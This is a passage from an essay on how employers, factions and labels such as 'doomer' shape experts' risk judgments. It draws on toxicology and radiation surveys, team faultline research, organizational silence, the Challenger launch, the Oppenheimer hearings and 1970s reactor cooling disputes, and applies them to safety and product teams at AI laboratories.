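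These are small effects on subjects that divide Americans sharply. Some participants may have changed their answers because they could tell what the researchers wanted, a possibility that Bowes and colleagues raise for evidence against a person's own side. The researchers also chose sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally, which removed the influence that Cohen had studied. People may therefore follow evidence fairly well on a divisive subject unless it is attributed to a rival. Comparing Cohen's students with these participants can't confirm this, because the two sets of experiments differ in many other ways.

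### Chemical risk and the employer

Experts in chemical, nuclear and radiation risk judge risks differently depending on the type of employer they work for, a pattern called the affiliation effect. One of the clearest examples followed a proposal by American regulators in the late 1970s for identifying and regulating workplace chemicals that cause cancer. Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, noticed that views on the proposal's scientific assumptions seemed to vary with people's jobs. To check, Lynn interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists (specialists who control workplace health hazards) from industry, universities and government.

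Lynn asked scientists whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. The evidence was inconclusive, and believing in a threshold makes it easier to accept some exposure as safe. Among industry scientists, 80% believed in one, compared with 61% in universities and 37% in government. Lynn also asked whether a chemical shown conclusively to cause tumours in laboratory animals should count as a risk to humans. Among industry scientists, 27% agreed, compared with 52% in universities and 69% in government.

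In the same interviews, 89% of the industry scientists supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose, and very few wanted environmental regulations weakened. They disagreed with government scientists more about what the dangers were than about whether dangers were worth preventing.

Their answers also correlated with their politics. Of the 49 people who believed in thresholds and had voted for Reagan or Carter in 1980, 31 had chosen Reagan. Of the 26 who did not believe in thresholds, 18 had chosen Carter. A presidential vote has no bearing on how cells respond to small doses, so this looks like the packaging of unrelated beliefs that Williams discusses. But employer and politics overlapped heavily (74% of the industry scientists had voted for Reagan), so it is hard to say which mattered.

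Experts may also start from different assumptions in good faith because they learned the profession at different times. Older academics believed in thresholds more often than younger ones did. Lynn suggests that the older academics had entered the field when workers' exposures were high and the scientific advice seemed clear, and that the rules of the 1970s may have struck them as excessive.

Surveys of toxicologists found a similar gap. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarizes a 1992 survey of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology. Toxicologists in industry were somewhat more confident than others that animal tests predict effects on human health, but they tended to be less confident than others when a test pointed to cancer. In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey with 150 Canadian toxicologists and found a smaller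 gap in the same direction.

| Statement | Industry | University | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogens have a safe threshold (Lynn) | 80% | 61% | 37% |
| Tumours in animals imply a risk to humans (Lynn) | 27% | 52% | 69% |
| Evidence of cancer in animals makes cancer in humans reasonably sure (United States) | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| The same statement (Canada) | 42% | 58% | 56% |

The Canadian toxicologists also answered a more general question, whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, and about 70% in each type of job agreed. Agreement with the statement about cancer was 13 points lower among academics, 12 in government and 26 in industry. This is more suspicious than a simple gap between employers, because people who distrust animal tests should distrust them whatever the tests find. The industry toxicologists mostly lost confidence when the finding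 could hurt a chemical company.

Their reasons may still have been good. The claim that a chemical will cause cancer in people is stronger than the claim that animals are reliable predictors. Toxicologists in industry also had more experience of product testing and of working with humans, which might have taught them to doubt positive results. Slovic and colleagues warn that toxicologists with different employers also differ in many such ways. The groups were also small, with between 37 and 60 people each, so a gap of 15 percentage points amounts to between six and nine people.

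The Canadian survey included a technical exercise in which no company's reputation was at stake. Participants read the results of four animal studies of bromoethane, an industrial chemical identified only as "Chemical B", and judged how strongly each study pointed to cancer. Only eight people matched the majority of an official expert panel on all four. Toxicologists who gave higher ratings to hazards in general, from nuclear power to street drugs, were slightly more likely to find evidence of cancer in the male rats. The correlation was 0.16, so their general hazard ratings accounted for less than 3% of the variation in their answers.

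### Nuclear energy and radiation

Scientists' risk judgments vary with their field as well as their employer. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Regardless of field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants or for federal organizations or private research laboratories.

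Federal employees were therefore among the less worried scientists, while the government scientists in Lynn's interviews were the most worried. Working for the government does not seem to make people cautious in itself. Their caution may depend on whether their part of the government regulates a hazard or produces one, as the federal nuclear weapons laboratories do.

Rothman and Lichter (1987) argue in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that worry about new technologies among certain elite groups in the United States is partly a surrogate for criticism of American society. On this view, an argument about reactor safety is also an argument about who holds power, so better data on reactors would settle only part of it. By the same reasoning, someone content with American society could have an equally political reason not to worry.

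In a later study of radiation standards, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) asked scientists separately what they believed and what they thought regulators should assume, which most of these surveys did not do. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* compared 872 scientists at four national laboratories with 865 members of a network run by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an organization that has often criticized nuclear programmes. All had a master's degree or a doctorate. They chose between three models of how small doses of radiation affect cancer risk. In the threshold model, doses below a certain level do minimal harm. In the linear model, harm is proportional to dose, even at the smallest doses. In the supralinear model, small doses do more harm than the linear model predicts.

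| Model | Most likely: laboratories | Most likely: UCS | For standards: laboratories | For standards: UCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70.2% | 47.7% | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| Linear | 12.0% | 21.1% | 43.2% | 36.2% |
| Supralinear | 2.6% | 9.8% | 17.2% | 35.7% |
| Don't know | 15.2% | 21.4% | 12.1% | 12.3% |

The share choosing the threshold model differed by more than 22 points between the two groups. But the model was the most popular choice in both, so even the critics of nuclear programmes picked the model that implies the least danger more often than any other. Anyone who inferred their scientific beliefs from the safety standards they wanted would have been wrong about many of them.

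Both groups also became more cautious when asked about standards, and to about the same extent. Excluding "don't know" answers, 53% of the laboratory scientists and 50% of the UCS members wanted regulators to assume a more dangerous model than the one they themselves thought most likely. Fewer than 1% in either group wanted regulators to assume a safer one.

Barke and colleagues then examined who made this cautious shift. Among scientists who thought the threshold model most likely, each additional point on a seven-point scale of egalitarian views raised the odds of recommending the supralinear model by about 35%. Scientists who were more willing to impose risks on individuals for the good of society were less likely to recommend it. After the researchers controlled for these views, age, gender and field, group membership made no detectable difference.

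The analysis behind that result covered the step from belief to recommendation, not the 22-point gap in belief, so it does not show that affiliation is irrelevant. Values belong in that step, since a scientist can want a margin of safety without misjudging any evidence. The result gives Rothman and Lichter some indirect support, because the egalitarian scale included statements about taxing corporations and the rich and about the harm that big corporations do. But placement on a scale from liberal to conservative predicted nothing once the model included the other views. All the measured views and characteristics together accounted for only about 17% of the variation.

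### What a survey of employers cannot show

In all these surveys, experts' risk judgments varied with where they worked, sometimes by a large margin. The surveys do not show that employers or camps caused the gaps. A toxicologist who thinks most chemicals are safe may apply to a chemical company, while a more worried classmate joins a regulator. Barke and colleagues name this kind of selection as a likely cause, along with peer influence and organizational interests. Selection is especially plausible for the UCS, which people join because they agree with it. Its members were also about ten years older than the laboratory scientists, and only 11% of them were engineers, compared with 47% at the laboratories.

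Each survey questioned people only once, so none could follow a scientist from one job to another. Even following them would not fully solve the problem, for the reasons Shalizi and Thomas give, since people may change jobs because their views are already changing. The same doubt applies to the gap Field found between AI safety researchers and industry staff.

None of the surveys varied a label either, for example by giving toxicologists the same animal study under a chemical company's name or a public agency's. Experiments with the public have come closer. In one, people forecast a climate trend with party symbols either shown or hidden. Without such a test on experts, the claim that labels distort how they read evidence rests on an analogy with voters.

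These surveys also differ from a factional dispute because Lynn compared people with different employers, not the safety and product teams of one company. Such teams share commercial interests and documents and often eat together, all of which should make their judgments more alike. But they also compete for the same money and for influence over the same decisions, which a company toxicologist and a government toxicologist rarely do. The gap between industry and government is therefore a poor guide to the size of a gap between factions.

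Even a large gap between groups leaves many exceptions. Someone who guessed that every industry scientist in Lynn's study believed in thresholds and that no government scientist did would be wrong about 20% of the industry scientists and 37% of the government scientists. A chair who assumes the "product person" speaks for everyone in product would make the same kind of error, and would not find out unless the others spoke.

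### Judges inside and outside the law

Another study by Kahan and colleagues, published in 2016, provides some of the best evidence that professional training can protect judgment. The researchers gave problems of legal interpretation to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They varied details that were legally irrelevant but would appeal to people with particular cultural values. Members of the public answered in line with their values, and law students did so slightly less strongly, but judges and lawyers did not.

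The same judges divided along cultural lines, much as the public did, when the researchers asked them about subjects such as climate change and the legalization of marijuana. So they were not unusually open-minded, and whatever protected them from this division applied only to legal problems.

The protection could come from training, from years of practice, or from selection, if lawyers who can't set their values aside tend to leave the profession. The students' results suggest that choosing to study law is not enough, so a computer science degree may not protect a new graduate's judgment of AI systems either.

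It is harder to say which questions fall within an expert's profession. Judges share a method for interpreting statutes and can check whether other judges followed it, but scientists had no equivalent for deciding whether carcinogens have a threshold. Lynn borrows the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-science" for such questions, which sound scientific but which science cannot yet answer. Lynn found the strong links with politics on a question of this kind.

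A laboratory's staff face both types of question. Engineers from rival factions will probably agree on whether a safeguard blocked a set of attacks in last week's tests, because they share a method for checking. There is no agreed method for judging whether the next system could cause a catastrophe, so their training may protect them much less from factional bias. Agreement does not prove accuracy in either case. The judges agreed with one another, but people who learned the same method can share its mistakes.

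## How organizations turn labels into separate teams, silence and departures

An organization can misjudge a risk even if every engineer reads the evidence fairly, because the people who worry about the risk keep quiet or have already left. Labels can contribute to both the silence and the departures, especially when people with different labels already work in separate teams.

### When differences line up

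In 1998, the management researchers Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan introduced the term "faultline" for a division that arises when several differences within a team, such as discipline, department and seniority, fall along the same line. For example, a release committee might have two members from the safety department and two from product, of whom two are former academics and two are former software developers. A faultline would arise if safety sent both academics and product sent both developers, because no member would share a background with anyone from the other department. If each department sent one academic and one developer instead, every member would have a counterpart in the other department with the same background.

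The usual measure of a faultline is the share of the team's total variation that the best split into two subgroups accounts for:

faultline strength = largest possible value of (variation between subgroups ÷ total variation)

Researchers turn each trait into a number, such as 1 for safety and 0 for product, and measure variation by adding up squared distances from the team's average. They then try every way of dividing the team in two and keep the highest ratio. A team of four has seven possible divisions.

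| | Traits coincide | Traits cross |
|---|---|---|
| First member | Safety, academic | Safety, academic |
| Second member | Safety, academic | Safety, developer |
| Third member | Product, developer | Product, academic |
| Fourth member | Product, developer | Product, developer |
| Faultline strength | 1 | 0.5 |

In both committees, every member is half a unit from the average on each trait, so each trait contributes 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the total variation is 2. When the traits coincide, dividing the committee by department puts two identical people on each side, so all the variation is between the sides and the strength is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. When the traits cross, dividing by department captures the variation in department but none in background, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Dividing by background also gives 0.5, and the other five divisions give a third or less, so the strength is 0.5.

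Suppose colleagues start calling the two safety members of the crossed committee "doomers". If a researcher counts the label as a third trait, the faultline strength rises to about 0.67, because the label follows the department. The formula can't show whether the label should count. The label may only repeat what everybody knew about who works where, or it may change how the four treat one another. The common measures are also hard to apply to a whole laboratory, because they suit only small groups and two or at most three attributes, as *Identifying Organizational Faultlines with Latent Class Cluster Analysis* (2024) points out.

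### Whether people notice the division

A faultline in the personnel records may have no effect on anyone. *The faultline activation process and the effects of activated faultlines* calls such a faultline dormant, and activated once members see the team as made up of subgroups. It proposes that the pattern of who feels entitled to what can activate a faultline. In a laboratory, an argument over which department deserves the next batch of computing power might activate one. Names for the two sides might also do so, although that is an extrapolation.

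Thatcher and Patel retracted *Demographic Faultlines* (2011) after finding errors that they believed might affect its conclusions, according to Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing*, so its figures should not be relied on. The paper had combined 39 studies of 4,366 teams and reported that stronger faultlines went with more conflict, less cohesion and worse performance. Bezrukova et al. (2015) quote its correlation with performance as −0.14, which would account for about 2% of the variation.

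Both researchers also worked on a much larger analysis, *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), which covered 168 studies and 24,953 teams. Dormant faultlines were again associated with more conflict. They had no direct relationship with performance overall, but were associated with worse performance in laboratory experiments and in teams below top management. Most of the harm came through activation. Once the researchers accounted for activation, dormant faultlines were associated with better exchange and use of information.

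These results suggest that a company can safely put academics and developers on the same committee as long as they don't come to see each other as opponents. The results don't prove that such divisions cause bad work, because members of a failing project may split into sides over whose fault it is. The evidence is also indirect, because it concerns conflict and team performance rather than the accuracy of risk estimates.

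*Why do faultlines matter?* (2007) uses a computer model to show how a faultline could produce camps with different opinions. In the model, people influence and seek out those who resemble them, and reject and avoid those who do not. Faultlines damaged the simulated teams even when members' initial opinions had nothing to do with their demographic traits. If this happened in a laboratory, the safety and product departments could end up disagreeing about a risk even though neither had hired people with a particular view of it. The model shows only that these assumptions are enough to produce the effect, not how often real teams behave this way.

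In a study of 42 top management teams, divisions of gender, tenure and job function did less harm in teams with shared objectives. A safety team with a target for incidents prevented and a product team with a target for launch dates don't share an objective. Meyer, Shemla and colleagues (2015) argue that a faultline affects people differently depending on whether the team leader belongs to their subgroup, and that a crisis increases the difference because the leader's support then matters more. *Structuring reality through the faultlines lens* (2019) links activated faultlines to doubts about whether each subgroup deserves its status. On this account, a safety team that thinks the product team gets its way unfairly may turn a discussion of a test result into a fight over status.

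### How a label discounts a warning

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) gave that name to employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems, which they think starts with management. Managers dislike negative feedback, particularly from subordinates. Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* describes how managers may ignore it, call it inaccurate or attack the credibility of whoever brought it. Some managers also believe that employees mostly look after themselves and that disagreement is unhealthy. A manager with these beliefs may mistake an objection to a new plan for fear of change and never consider whether the plan is bad.

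A label makes this easier, because it gives the manager a reason to discount a warning before hearing it. Kahan's likelihood ratio shows how much this can matter. Suppose a manager puts the chance of an incident at 5%, and an engineer warns against the release. If the engineer objects to 90% of the releases that go wrong and 10% of those that go well, the warning has a ratio of 9 and should raise the manager's estimate to about 32%. If the engineer instead objects to 80% of the releases that go well, the ratio is only about 1.1 and the estimate rises to 5.6%. A manager who knows the engineer as "the doomer" may assume the higher rate of false alarms without having counted them.

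Discounting the engineer's objection is fair if the engineer objects to nearly everything, which the manager could check by counting the releases this engineer has approved. But the discount applies only to the fact that the engineer objected. A log of a safeguard failing shows the same thing whoever brings it.

Employees seem to expect this treatment. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from part-time business classes at a large university. Of these, 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The fear they mentioned most often, in 12 interviews, was being seen negatively or labeled, for example as a "troublemaker" or "complainer". Eleven feared damaging relationships, ten thought speaking up would achieve nothing, and nine feared punishment. The paper gives the example of Joe,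 who is considered a troublemaker by his colleagues. When he asks a question in a meeting, they assume he is trying to cause trouble, though he may only want something clarified.

With so few interviews, the order of these fears could easily change in another sample. The interviews also recorded what people expected to happen if they spoke up, which may be worse than what would have happened. People most often kept quiet about a colleague's or boss's poor performance, not a technical danger. Still, an engineer who leaves a worry out of a review to avoid being called a doomer would be doing something similar. This is label avoidance, which means changing what one says about a risk to avoid being placed in a camp.

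Silence can also spread through rumour. Morrison and Milliken describe an employee who dissents and soon misses a promotion. Colleagues may conclude the dissent was the reason, whether or not it was, and keep their own doubts to themselves. Managers may then take the silence for agreement. In 26 of the 34 cases Milliken and colleagues heard about, the employee thought others also knew about the problem and felt unable to raise it. An engineer who speaks up in such a company will look like the only one worried, which makes the label seem more accurate than it is.

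### The Challenger launch decision

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger looks at first like a case of managers discounting engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C).

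The presidential commission that investigated the accident described two camps, managers who cared about the schedule and the safety-minded engineers they had ignored for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her study with a similar explanation. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), she writes that she abandoned it in the thirteenth month, when she found that actions the commission had called rule violations followed NASA's rules. For example, the commission took "waiving" a launch constraint to mean ignoring it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review.

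Managers and engineers had also agreed with each other. When a flight came back with damaged O-rings, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it and then classed it as an acceptable risk. A successful flight afterwards made that decision a precedent, and over the years they accepted more and more damage. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. The engineers who opposed Challenger's last launch had produced the earlier risk assessments. Roger Boisjoly, who objected most strongly, had considered the boosters an acceptable risk until then.

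Vaughan explains the agreement partly by a shared profession. NASA's managers had trained as engineers, and both groups were used to trading safety against cost and schedule. Routine use had also made the language of warning less alarming. Boisjoly wrote in a 1985 memo that the O-ring problem could end in "catastrophe", which sounded alarming to the commission. But NASA used the word officially to classify the consequences of a failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category as the boosters. Colleagues could therefore read the memo calmly and not consider Boisjoly an alarmist.

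An organization can make a bad risk judgment without having factions. Its members can share a mistake for years because none of them has a reason to question it. The commission's picture of two camps came partly from its choice of witnesses. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference before the launch, and the commission called the seven who opposed launching and none of those who favoured it.

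The case does not show that divisions between groups are harmless. The argument on the last night was heated, and Thiokol's managers ended up opposing some of their own engineers. One engineer later regretted not doing everything possible to stop the launch. He explained that he was not of the right grade, so his silence came from rank and involved no label. Vaughan still sees the outcome as conformity, because everyone followed the usual rules about what counted as a good enough argument. When she sent the participants her draft, only Boisjoly objected to its interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because an explanation that depends so heavily on culture makes it hard to say what any one person could have done differently.

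### How departures change an average

People who think their organization is making a mistake can also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called this exit and contrasted it with voice, which means staying and trying to change things. Loyalty can make people stay and use their voice when they would otherwise leave. A label can push them to leave by making voice less effective and more unpleasant. Milliken and colleagues interviewed a finance worker who said that coworkers labelled "difficult to work with" often left because they could no longer enjoy the job. Another interviewee, from an accounting firm, said that the firm treated people who left as traitors and never asked why they were leaving.

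Departures can change an organization's apparent view of a risk even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a company has 100 staff, of whom 30 put the chance of a serious incident at 20% and 70 put it at 2%. The average is 7.4%. If 15 of the worried staff leave, the average among the remaining 85 is about 5.2%. A survey would show the same drop if those 15 stayed but didn't respond.

| What 15 of the worried staff do | People answering | Average estimate |
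|---|---|---|
| Stay and answer candidly | 100 | 7.4% |
| Leave | 85 | 5.2% |
| Stay but skip the survey | 85 | 5.2% |
| Leave, and people who say 2% replace them | 100 | 4.7% |
| Stay but write 2% | 100 | 4.7% |

If the company had also finished a round of successful tests, its managers might think the tests had reassured everyone. They could check by comparing the answers of people who took both surveys. If the only change was that 15 people left, the other 85 will have averaged 5.2% both times. That check fails if worried staff stay and write 2%, because their answers change even though their opinions don't. Reporting the median would not help either, because it is 2% in every row of the table and would never have shown that 30 people were worried.

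The lower average could be more accurate if the people who left overestimated the danger, but the company has no new evidence that they did. It has also lost whatever they knew about the system, unless they wrote it down or keep warning about it from outside. Safety researchers have left both OpenAI and Anthropic, but a count of such departures can't show whether the colleagues who stayed have changed their minds.

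One round of departures may also lead to another. In the example, worried staff fall from 30% of the company to 18%. Morrison and Milliken expect people who differ from the majority to feel more pressure to keep quiet, so the remaining 15 may find it harder to speak up and more attractive to leave.

### The case for a separate safety team

Spreading worried staff across the organization may keep a faction from forming, but it can also hide the disagreement. In the example, if each of ten ten-person teams had three worried members, they would be outvoted seven to three on every team, and the company's average of 7.4% would match nobody's opinion. If the 30 formed a safety team with its own report, managers would see separate estimates of 20% and 2% and could ask each side for its reasons. The separate report matters most when the minority knows something the majority does not.

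A separate team also lets people specialize. Someone who spends all year trying to break safeguards will probably get better at it than a developer who tries for an hour before each release. And people can object more easily when objecting is part of their job. An employee who raises a problem unasked may look like a complainer, but a safety engineer who reports a failed test is doing assigned work and has colleagues who understand the result. Formal dissent channels can help people without such colleagues, though those people still have to decide to use them.

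The same arrangement can make the team's warnings less useful. If people expect the safety team to object whether or not a release is dangerous, they learn little from its objections. The team can counter this by saying clearly when it thinks a release is safe, so that its objections stand out. Developers may also stop looking for problems themselves if they think of safety as another department's job.

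Having a safety team does not by itself protect an organization. NASA had several safety organizations before the Challenger accident, and none of them stopped the flights with damaged O-rings. Vaughan blames structural secrecy, her term for how the way NASA organized its work hid the seriousness of the problem, even though many people knew about the damage. External safety regulators were independent but inspected only occasionally, and they heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had classed it as serious. Inside NASA, the lowest level of the pre-flight review involved thick packages of charts and day-long arguments. The top level got two pages and ten minutes, without the contradictory data. A safety team that sees only the product team's summary of its tests would have the same problem, so it needs the original results.

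A company can keep such a team and still weaken the faultline around it. If it recruits some safety engineers from product development and some product managers from research, a committee like the four-member one could have a faultline strength of 0.5 instead of 1. The safety team would keep its name, budget and separate estimate. But Thatcher and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit would depend on whether the two departments stopped seeing each other as opponents, which new recruits alone may not achieve.

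## Labels and disqualified critics in nuclear and genetic research

A manager who discounts warnings from "the doomer" may go further and ask whether that person should be giving advice at all, which moves the dispute from the claim to the person making it. Officials and scientists did this several times in disputes over nuclear weapons and reactors. Biologists arguing over dangerous experiments sometimes avoided it. Most of these disputes are old enough for later evidence to show how good the warnings were.

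### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. This weapon, then known as the Super, would use an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers for their opinion. Their chairman was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory when it designed the first atomic bombs.

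Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met in October 1949, and none would endorse the programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. It kept this technical estimate separate from its advice, which was not to pursue the weapon (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the bomb. They wrote that its power had no upper limit, so it might become a weapon of genocide, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to answer a Soviet attack. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing", but they wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge.

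The advisers therefore thought the bomb would probably work, and opposed it largely because of what it would do. Someone who knew only that they opposed the bomb might have guessed they thought it impossible. A general label such as "anti-nuclear" would not fit them, because the same report also favoured making more nuclear material, developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, and testing a "booster" that used a little fusion fuel to improve an atomic bomb.

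The committee partly mixed its estimate with its advice. In their own annex, the six wrote that it was "by no means certain" that anyone could develop the weapon. This is consistent with a better than even chance, but a reader who saw only the annex would probably think the project unlikely to succeed. The ninth adviser, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had sent Oppenheimer a letter in which he leaned toward a hydrogen bomb programme, but Oppenheimer did not mention the letter in his report to the AEC.

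President Truman rejected the advice in January 1950. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, three years after the meeting, so the committee's technical estimate holds up well. Its six-member majority had also thought the Soviet Union might not have the weapon within a decade. That judgment looks worse, because the Soviet Union tested one in November 1955.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York (1975) examined what might have happened if Truman had followed the advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. In the worst case he thought plausible, it would still have tested its bomb in November 1955. But the United States would have detected an earlier Soviet test in 1953, begun its own crash programme and succeeded between September 1955 and April 1956. Meanwhile, it would have had a 500-kiloton atomic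 bomb. York thought it more likely that the Soviet Union, without an American test to learn from, would have taken until 1957 or 1958. He concluded that people who believed the advice would have led to disaster, as was common, were almost surely wrong. Nobody can test his analysis, and it depends on the United States reacting quickly in 1953, but it shows that the advice was at least defensible on military grounds.

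### How the adviser became the issue

In May 1953, *Fortune* magazine accused Oppenheimer of leading a conspiracy against the Air Force's strategy of nuclear retaliation. The anonymous article called the conspirators "ZORC", from the initials of Oppenheimer, Rabi and two other physicists, Jerrold Zacharias and Charles Lauritsen. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *ZORC Conspiracy* (2016), an Air Force reserve officer wrote the article and had worked on it with Lewis Strauss, an old opponent of Oppenheimer's who soon became chairman of the AEC.

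The physicists had argued that the country needed better defences against bombers, such as early-warning radar. Anyone could check that argument by estimating how many bombers radar would detect. An accusation of belonging to a secret group is much harder to answer, since a real conspirator would also deny it. David Griggs, an Air Force witness, later testified that Zacharias had written the four letters on a blackboard at a meeting, although Griggs had told the FBI that he was somewhat confused about the matter. He also wrongly recalled that people likely to share Oppenheimer's opinions had served on an advisory panel whose conclusions he disliked.

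In December 1953 the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's access to secret information. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent him a list of charges, which the website *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* quotes at length. Most concerned his left-wing associations before and during the war. In the last, Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds and "by claiming that it was not feasible", and had persuaded other scientists not to work on it. In the same paragraph, Nichols quoted the committee's estimate of a better than even chance of success.

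A board of three heard 40 witnesses in April and May 1954. One of them, quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, said that Oppenheimer dominated the committee so completely that its views were essentially his. If so, the board could treat the opinion of eight scientists as one man's influence. But two of the eight had written a separate opinion, and all eight had led major wartime projects. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, testified that after Truman's decision Oppenheimer had neither hindered the programme nor recruited for it, according to the summary in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*.

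The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal, was unusually good at keeping secrets, and had not openly opposed the programme after Truman's decision. Two of its three members still recommended against restoring his access. Time's *A Matter of Character* quotes their finding that opposition to the bomb had delayed it, and that this had affected the country's security "whatever the motivation". The two members thought the work would have gone faster if Oppenheimer had supported it enthusiastically.

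That may be true, since people listened to him. But by that standard, an adviser's influence is a fault, and anyone who argues successfully against a weapon becomes a security risk if the government later decides to build it. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked how scientists could risk advising the government if a later board might weigh their enthusiasm. A 1954 statement published by the American Institute of Physics also warned that charges based on policy disagreement would harm the country.

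The commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one, but for different reasons. The majority relied on what it called fundamental defects in Oppenheimer's character and on his continuing associations. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the dissenting commissioner, Smyth (1954), found that the evidence did not support the hydrogen bomb charges in any way. The case had begun partly as a dispute about the bomb, but the ruling on Oppenheimer's character did not settle whether his advice had been good.

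Nobody can show that the advice caused Oppenheimer's removal. He had lied to security officers in 1943 about an attempt to get information for the Soviet Union, which even Smyth called inexcusable. President Eisenhower had tightened the rules on government employees in 1953, and officials feared that Senator Joseph McCarthy would take up the case. But the government had known about the lie for years and kept employing him. The process was also unfair, because the FBI was secretly recording Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passing reports to Strauss. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1954) pointed out that he had four lawyers and could cross-examine every witness. In 2022 Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm cancelled the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules.

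### Doubts about emergency cooling

The AEC also licensed civilian reactors while promoting nuclear power, so it had to judge warnings that could delay its own programme. One set of warnings concerned the emergency system that floods a reactor's core with water if the normal cooling water escapes.

In late 1970, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling in a small model reactor. According to a history of reactor regulation from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator, steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break that had let the normal water escape. The model's core was only nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. It also had a single cooling loop, where commercial reactors had two to four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. Because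 of these differences, the test did not show that a real system would fail, but it did show that the methods engineers used to predict performance had missed something important. One of the scientists thought a real core would flood but said "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had meanwhile tested the metal tubes that hold a reactor's fuel. If the tubes become brittle and shatter, the core can collapse and water can no longer circulate through it. Manufacturers said the tubes would survive up to 2,700°F (about 1,480°C). In the Oak Ridge tests, they became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F and after 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

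The AEC tried to keep both sets of results inside the agency and at first did not tell the congressional committee that oversaw it. The *Washington Post* published the story in May 1971. The commissioners had motives for secrecy unrelated to factional labels. They had more than fifty plant applications under review, some regions were short of electricity, and President Nixon was about to announce an energy plan that relied on nuclear power. Members of an internal task force also disagreed about the designs. Most thought they were cautious enough, while others thought the computer programs behind them were unproven. The commissioners issued interim rules in June without waiting for the task force's final report.

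Even the AEC's own divisions saw the matter differently. George Kavanagh, a senior manager, told Congress in 1967 that researchers were usually disappointed when regulators still had questions after an expensive experiment, and regulators were disappointed when researchers could not give them a full answer. Neither group had to be biased for that to happen, but it would have made it easy for each to see the other's complaints as typical of the job.

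### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

Critics could not easily challenge the interim rules in licensing cases for individual plants. A court ruling published by Justia describes one case in which opponents raised 31 objections. The licensing board rejected 17 and sent one to a hearing. After three others were dropped, the board treated the remaining ten as challenges to the AEC's rules, which only the commissioners could consider. The AEC held a national hearing on the rules from January 1972 to July 1973. Time reported that the critics represented 60 citizen groups.

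The AEC's independent safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), refused to take part. The ACRS (1972) told the AEC's chairman that it should give the public its advice only in written consensus reports. This protected individual members from pressure, but it also hid their disagreements. The NRC history shows they had been divided over whether they would learn much about large reactors from the AEC's main reactor safety experiment.

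Another insider, Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge, testified that he and several colleagues doubted the interim rules, and internal documents revealed similar doubts among the AEC's regulatory staff. These doubts lent support to outside critics. *The Dangers of Nuclear Power* (Edwards, 1972) describes physicists at a Canadian university who regarded opponents of nuclear plants as "hysterical alarmists" and jeered when someone mentioned John Gofman, a scientist who had criticized the AEC while working at one of its laboratories. Edwards was an opponent himself and may have exaggerated. A physicist who held that view could no longer dismiss doubts about emergency cooling as outsiders' hysteria, because specialists at Oak Ridge shared them.

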